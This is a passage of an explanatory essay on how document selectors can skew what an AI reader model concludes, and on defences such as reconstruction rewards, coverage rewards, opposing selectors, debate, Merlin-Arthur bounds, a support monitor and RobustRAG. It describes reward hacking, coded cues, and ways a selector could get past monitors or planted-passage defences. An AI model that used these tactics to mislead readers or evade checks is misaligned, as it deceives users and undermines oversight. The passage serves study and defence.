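The selector left out much less of the useful text, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the beer reviews but not at all on the other task. In a separate test on beer reviews that covered several qualities, the share of selected words that matched human annotations rose from 68 to 86 per cent. But even with the penalty, the leftover words of a review were enough to predict its verdict almost three-quarters of the time, partly because the selector could keep only about eight words.

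The penalty discourages a document selector from leaving out text that points to the correct answer, but not text that points away from it. In the museum example, a selector that sends the two recent articles leaves out three old ones that name Young. A third model that reads only those three cannot produce the name Xu, so its error is high and the selector incurs no penalty. In the battery example, sending three complaints would score better than sending the proportionate sample, because the documents left out would support "no" less strongly. Complement control therefore works against codes but encourages one-sided contexts when the selector is right about the answer. The penalty would also miss a coded cue that the selector sends along with all the evidence.

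### Rewarding a summary for what it can restore

A developer can remove the reader's answer from the reward altogether. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, train a 2-billion-parameter model to summarize the history of an agent working on a long task. During training, the software cuts the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A second, frozen model sees the summary, the visible blocks and the most recent messages, and tries to rewrite the hidden blocks. A judge then compares each attempt with the original, and the summarizer's reward is

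*R* = average of (*r* + *p*) − λ × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

For each hidden block, *r* is the share of the original content that the second model recovered, and *p* is the share of the second model's text that the original supports. A summary at half the maximum length with *r* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.8 receives a reward of 1.35 when λ is 0.1, the value that worked best. The second model can often guess routine text from the visible blocks, so the summarizer increases its reward most by including what is hard to guess.

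The table compares this training with training on a judge's direct rating of the summary. All the summaries come from the same small model, and all scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the agent reads | Web research | Software repairs | Questions about past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summary, no training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summary, trained on direct ratings | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
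| Summary, trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

On the two agent tasks, the summaries lowered performance by 0.04 and cut the cost of running the agent by about three-quarters. Performance fell far more on questions about past chats, because those questions can be about any detail, and a summary about a tenth as long as the original cannot include every detail.

The reward doesn't depend on any answer, so the summarizer gets no extra reward for stating one or for finding a slant that sways a particular reader. It could still learn phrases that raise its reward only because of quirks in its reconstructor or judge. But the same summaries also helped four agents from other companies, always more than the agents' own summaries did, so such phrases probably don't explain most of the gain.

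The greater weakness is that the reward measures how much content survives, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose a block contains 20 facts of equal size, and the software hides ten such blocks. Leaving out one fact lowers the reward by about 0.005, whether that fact is the one complaint that settles the question or the colour of the packaging. A summarizer with a small additional reward for "yes" could drop the complaint and lose almost none of its reconstruction reward. Rewarding reconstruction also preserves planted falsehoods as faithfully as anything else in the history.

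### Crediting the search separately

Other developers keep the reward for correct answers and add a separate one for finding evidence. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) first examined models that search and answer, trained only on whether their final answer was right. In nearly a quarter of its runs, the 3-billion-parameter version either failed to search, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one.

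They address this by training the model in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieves, even if it then answers wrongly. In the second, it earns 1 for a correct answer. Faulty searches fell from 23.4 to 7.0 per cent of runs. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 33.6 to 36.3 per cent for the smaller model and from 39.6 to 41.8 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. Using both rewards at once was less effective, giving the smaller model an average accuracy of 35.0 per cent.

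When first-stage training continued on the search reward alone, the share of correct answers collapsed after about 50 steps, while the share of runs that retrieved the answer kept rising. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had begun to exploit the reward, so they switch to the second stage just before the collapse.

This drop came from neglecting the answer, and a separate frozen reader would prevent that. A selector could still exploit the reward by choosing a passage that contains the correct answer but has nothing to do with the question. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", almost any page contains it. The invented list of directors for *Inception* earned much the same kind of reward.

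Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, pay for specific evidence instead. They break each training question into smaller ones and record which passages answer them. The measure of coverage is

coverage = smaller questions with all their passages retrieved ÷ all the smaller questions

One question was which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search found that the king was Naratheinkha and that a man named Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was the king's father. Coverage is therefore two-thirds, because the search found two of the three facts needed. A reward for finding the answer, "Pagan dynasty", would have given full credit despite the missing fact.

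Huang and colleagues also change which words receive the credit. Normally, every word the model writes in an attempt shares one advantage. They give each search query an extra amount based on how much new evidence it found compared with the same step in other attempts. The average score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 51.3 to 54.3. Adding the same coverage reward to the whole attempt raised it only to 52.6, and shuffling the credit so that it went to the wrong attempts gave a score of 52.2.

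The extra credit taught the model to find more evidence. On 1,200 test questions with annotated evidence, average coverage rose from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent, and the number of questions with complete evidence rose from 142 to 167. At any given level of coverage, however, the model's answers were not clearly better than before, so there was little sign that it made better use of the evidence.

A selector rewarded for coverage cannot earn much from a stray mention of the answer, but it can leave out anything the annotators did not list without losing reward. Huang and colleagues list the passages that lead to the correct answer, so the selector earns nothing for passing on a true document that is evidence against that answer. Annotators could list such documents too. For the vacuum cleaner's battery, they would list the four favourable reviews as well as the eight complaints, and the selector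 would earn the full coverage reward only by passing on all twelve.

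## Opposing selectors and readers that check the evidence

A coverage reward applies only to documents that annotators have listed. A second selector with the opposite aim can find missing evidence without such a list. If the vacuum cleaner's maker rewards its selector when the reader answers "yes", a rival's selector rewarded for "no" will show the reader complaints that the maker's selector left out.

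### What a second persuader changes

In the earlier courtroom example, the prosecutor's best policy was to report 60 of 100 defendants as guilty, although only 30 were. A defence lawyer who earns 1 for every acquittal and can also commission any investigation would order a test that identifies the 30 innocent defendants among the 60, and the judge would acquit them.

The same reasoning rules out every other partial disclosure. The defence gains from another test if the judge convicts a group that may include innocent people, and the prosecutor gains from one if the judge acquits a group that may include guilty people. Only full disclosure leaves neither side able to gain from another test, so the judge is right about all 100 defendants instead of 70.

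Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, work out when competition can be relied on in this way. They compare it with collusion, in which the senders choose their policies together to maximize their total payoff. Write ⟨P⟩ for the distribution of beliefs that a set of policies P produces in a Bayesian receiver. Their condition, called Blackwell-connectedness, concerns any sender *i* and any outcome ⟨π⟩ that the senders could reach together. If ⟨π⟩ is at least as informative as what the other senders provide, ⟨π₋ᵢ⟩, then sender *i* must have a policy πᵢ such that

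⟨π₋ᵢ ∪ πᵢ⟩ = ⟨π⟩

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender can add any missing information without the others' help. The main step in the proof is that if collusion were more informative than some equilibrium, at least one sender would prefer the collusive outcome. That sender could produce it alone, so the supposed equilibrium would not be one.

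Their counterexample has two drug companies, each of which can reveal everything about its own drug or nothing. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given consumer. Half the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if its chance of working well is above 50 per cent.

| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
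| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The figures are the two companies' shares of consumers. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal what they know. The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug, because exposing the rival is profitable. Opposing selectors should therefore have access to the same pool, because two sellers' selectors that each see only their own product's reviews may compete by staying silent.

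The result also depends on assumptions that selectors can easily break. It assumes that the senders choose at the same time, before they know the facts, and that providing information takes no resources. It also assumes that the receiver can process everything, so no sender can hide another's messages among useless ones. If senders move in turn, one may keep quiet because speaking would provoke a damaging reply.

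Selectors read the pool before they choose, but this model assumes they don't. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result by Milgrom and Roberts (1986) for senders who already have verifiable evidence. It shows that the receiver learns the state if every possible state has some sender who wants the receiver to know it. Two opposed selectors meet this condition on a yes-or-no question, because one of them always benefits if the reader learns the truth.

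But the senders' aims have to differ. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that when senders' interests are exactly opposed, typically every equilibrium fully reveals the state. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) finds that several senders with perfectly aligned aims are nearly equivalent to one. Two selectors trained on the same approval reward would be close to that case. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased both the information revealed and the receiver's payoff, but the senders did not disclose everything.

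### Three places each

Limited space can remove the benefit altogether. Suppose the maker's and the rival's selectors can each pass on up to three of the twelve reviews. The maker's sends three favourable reviews and the rival's sends three complaints. These cancel out, so the reader still puts the chance that the battery lasts at 50 per cent, although all twelve reviews together support 3 per cent.

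Seeing three reviews of each kind doesn't help a reader judge whether a battery is good or poor, even if it knows how both selectors work, because good and poor batteries are equally likely to have at least three of each. The reader sees three of each for about three products in four. For the rest, one selector runs out of suitable reviews, so the reader can tell which kind is more common in the pool.

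Over many products, the reader is right about 63 per cent of the time. A careful reader does equally well with the maker's selector alone, and better, at 78 per cent, with three reviews drawn at random. The rival's selector does correct the false confidence of a selection-naive reader, whose belief falls from 93 to 50 per cent. But it adds useful evidence only if the limit on reviews leaves room for it. With no limit, the two selectors would together show the reader all twelve reviews.

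### Selectors that each defend an answer

Perez and colleagues tested opposing selectors on the same school exams they had used for selectors working alone. There was one selector for each answer option, and all of them contributed to a single context. At each step, the selector for option *i* chose the sentence *s* that maximized

*p*(*i* | *s* and all sentences chosen so far, question, options)

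Each selector could see the sentences already chosen, including its opponents', so it could respond to the evidence against its answer. People then answered 100 questions from each exam using only the combined sentences, which made up about a fifth of the passage.

| What people read | RACE, % correct | DREAM, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7 | 79.1 |
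| Opposing selectors, word matching | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Opposing selectors, search using BERT | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| Opposing selectors, learned | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| Sentences chosen by a person | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |

People who saw one sentence from one learned selector on RACE were right only about 51 per cent of the time, by the earlier estimate. Accuracy rose to 71.6 per cent when people saw the sentences for all four options, so showing opposing sentences removed most of the harm.

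It is less clear that opposing selectors do better than a selector with no side to defend. Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question did nearly as well on RACE, and on DREAM it did better than two of the three opposing versions in the table. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

Opposing selectors helped a model more when the passages were longer than those it had trained on. Perez and colleagues trained a BERT reader on passages of up to 12 sentences and tested it on passages of at least 27. Its accuracy was 44.1 per cent with the full passage, 44.7 per cent with random sentences and up to 50.2 per cent with sentences from opposing selectors. The selectors competed in pairs, and the reader averaged each answer's probability over the contests that included it. On short passages, the selectors made almost no difference.

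In an older experiment, described in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei had two agents argue over which digit a handwritten image showed. The agents saw the whole image and revealed pixels to a judge, a weak classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when the agents chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

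Later work replaced the classifier with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent, and of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. When they made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by choosing the strongest of several draft arguments, judges chose the correct answer more often.

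Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), found that debate worked better than a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when they had no such text. A selector's reader is normally in the first situation, since it cannot see the rest of the pool. However, a selector that only copies documents cannot explain why a quotation misleads, as a debater can, so the reader has to notice the problem unaided.

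### Making codes unprofitable

An opposing selector can also remove the reward for meaningless codes, such as sending a text's first word for one label and its last word for the other. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this with three models for each label.

For the label "favourable review", a helpful selector picks words from favourable reviews and an opposing selector picks words from unfavourable ones. The reader sees one selection and predicts which kind of review it came from. The reader trains on selections from both, and the opposing selector is rewarded whenever the reader mistakes its selection for one from a favourable review.

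Suppose the helpful selector always sends a comma. Unfavourable reviews contain commas too, so the opposing selector can send one as well, and the reader can no longer distinguish them. The code stops paying. "Delicious" works better because few unfavourable reviews contain it. Chang and colleagues prove that the opposing selector's best policy sends each word with frequency

min(how often the helpful selector sends it, how often it occurs in unfavourable reviews)

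Suppose the helpful selector sends "delicious" from 40 per cent of favourable reviews, but only 5 per cent of unfavourable reviews contain the word. The opposing selector can then send it from at most that 5 per cent. The helpful selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class than in the other. The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class, and that the selectors choose each word without regard to the others. Real reviews break this assumption, since "good" means something different after "not".

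In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) remove the independence assumption and calculate how informative the selected features must be. A helpful selector, Merlin, sends part of an input to help the reader, Arthur, classify it correctly, while a hostile selector, Morgana, sends part of it to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the part and can answer "Don't know!".

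Without Morgana, Merlin can signal the right answer to Arthur with patches that aren't evidence for it. If pictures of boats and islands both show sea and sky, Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would learn this code. Morgana can exploit the code by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would then label an island.

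The guarantee concerns precision. To measure it, take a random input and the feature that Merlin selects from it, then check how often inputs containing that feature belong to the same class. With two classes, the bound is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) ÷ (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

- ε_c is the share of inputs that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's features, in whichever class this is higher.
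- ε_s is the share for which Morgana makes Arthur choose the wrong class, again in the worse class.
- B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one.
- α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin uses.
- κ is large when some set of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other.

If both error rates are 5 per cent and the other three quantities are 1, precision is at least 90 per cent. If κ is 6, the guarantee drops to 71 per cent.

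Wäldchen and colleagues use an example with 14 pictures to show why κ matters. One class has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures that each show one of those fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Merlin sends a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second whenever possible. Arthur is then right about 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two that show six items. Yet each fruit or fish appears in one picture from each class, so precision is only 50 per cent. This is consistent with the bound, which guarantees 36 per cent precision here because κ is 6.

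The other assumptions are that every input has one definite class and that the selectors can send only what the input contains. Neither selector has to play perfectly, but Morgana must be about as capable as Merlin, or a low ε_s will mean little. Nobody can yet check that κ is small for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the number of features an input can contain. For selections of three reviews from a pool of twelve, that limit is 220. If κ were that large, error rates of 5 per cent would guarantee a precision of only 3 per cent.

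Their experiments are more encouraging. On pairs of handwritten digits, measured precision was always above the bound calculated with small κ and α, although the bound was loose when Merlin could send only a few pixels. They also trained a system on census data to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for sending the feature "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur could still tell each person's sex. When training required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A heavier penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, so the system no longer discriminated by sex.

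The bound applies to any reader, including a frozen one, so a developer could train a hostile selector just to measure how easily the reader is fooled. A selection-naive reader would do badly on the vacuum cleaner question, because the hostile selector can find three favourable reviews for about three-quarters of the poor batteries. If the developer also trained the reader, the reader could learn to answer "don't know" when it sees three favourable reviews, which would be appropriate because three chosen reviews rarely settle the question.

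### A monitor that looks for direct support

A developer who can't retrain the reader can give it a second opinion. Hu and colleagues did this with their monitor for arranged posts. If *g* of the *n* posts would prove the claim, *a* only make it plausible and *u* count against it, the monitor calculates

promotion = (*g* + *a* − *u*) ÷ (*n*/2, rounded up)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It warns the reader if promotion is at least 0.5 and *g* is 0.

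One of their examples is the claim that an airport has closed. Suppose that four of seven posts describe delays or stranded passengers, one reports a normal landing, and two are irrelevant. Promotion is (4 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75, and no post proves the closure, so the monitor warns. A post quoting the official closure notice would prevent the warning.

The researchers tested 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using the same procedure to write persuasive posts for both. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged each claim with and without the monitor's help. A decision was correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. The monitor's help raised the share of correct decisions by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and rewrote the posts.

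It is hard to tell how much of this came from better judgement. With the monitor, the models could answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumour, and the warning told them to use that answer if the claim was merely plausible. A model that never accepted any claim would be right 66.4 per cent of the time. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3 and 76.8 per cent on the fictional versions, at most 10.4 points higher, and each scored lower on the real ones.

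The monitor probably warned about many true claims too, because it often finds no direct support for them. Support was missing more often for claims that require combining several posts, although the test included only eight true claims of that kind. A selector trained to get past the monitor could do so easily, because a single passage that the labelling model mistakes for proof turns off the warning.

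### Answering from separate documents

Other defences limit how much influence any one document can have. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which splits the passages into groups and has the reader answer from each group separately. One version extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each keyword. The reader then writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the probabilities that the reader computes from each group for the next word fragment.

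With simple voting, the guarantee comes from the fact that each passage can affect only one vote. Suppose ten passages, each in its own group, produce seven votes for "Xu" and three for "Young". An attacker who replaces one passage can at worst change the result to six against four, whatever the false passage contains. Replacing two could produce a tie. The developer can therefore certify the answer "Xu" against one malicious passage but not two.

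Xiang and colleagues calculate such guarantees for each question, and the guarantees hold even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered up to 71 per cent correctly with no attack and guaranteed a correct answer for up to 38 per cent. An ordinary reader answered 69 per cent correctly, with no guarantees. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. Most of the experiments allowed only one malicious passage, typically among ten.

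The method fails if malicious passages outnumber useful ones, as in the CamoDocs attack. The survey by Xu and colleagues finds that defences that combine evidence in this way often assume that malicious passages are in the minority. It also finds that researchers rarely test defences against attackers who know about them, with RobustRAG one of the few exceptions.

A selector that chooses every document the reader sees can mislead it without planting a false one. If it passes on three genuine favourable reviews of the vacuum cleaner, the vote is three to none for "yes". The software could even certify that replacing one of them with a false review wouldn't change the answer, because the vote would still be two to one. But the certificate covers only changes to the retrieved passages, not the omission of the other nine reviews. Voting over all twelve reviews would give eight votes to four for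 "no", but the reader would then have to process every review, which removes much of the reason for having a selector.

Separating documents also prevents the reader from comparing them. In the museum example, three old articles would produce three votes for Young and two recent ones would produce two for Xu, so Young, the wrong answer, would win. A reader that compares dates needs to see the articles together.

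### Telling the reader how the selector works

The theory of persuasion assumes that the receiver knows the signalling policy, so a developer could try to describe it in the reader's prompt. The developer can easily state the size of the pool and the selector's reward, but the reward does not fully determine the policy, since training may not find the one that earns the most reward.

A track record can replace an exact description. Suppose a developer runs the maker's selector on 100 products with good batteries and 100 with poor ones. The selector sends three favourable reviews for all of the good batteries and 75 of the poor ones. The prompt could then state that 100 of the 175 products for which it sent three favourable reviews (57 per cent) had good batteries. A careful reader would make the same correction, but software can do the calculation for it. The record would have to come from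 similar products.

Disclosure does not give the reader the missing evidence. At 57 per cent, the reader still answers "yes" for three-quarters of the poor batteries. It needs to see more of the pool to be right more often. Disclosure is therefore most useful when the reader can decline to answer or ask for more documents.

No published trial appears to have given a frozen language model an accurate description of a selector trained on its answers. The closest evidence suggests that a general warning is not enough, since Cheng and You's receivers were given one and still moved towards the sender's claims.

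A numerical record might work better with some readers. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on the sources' past accuracy, while GPT-5.4 mostly ignored it. A reader that can explain the selector's record correctly may still ignore it, so a developer would have to test whether the reader's answers change when the prompt includes the record.
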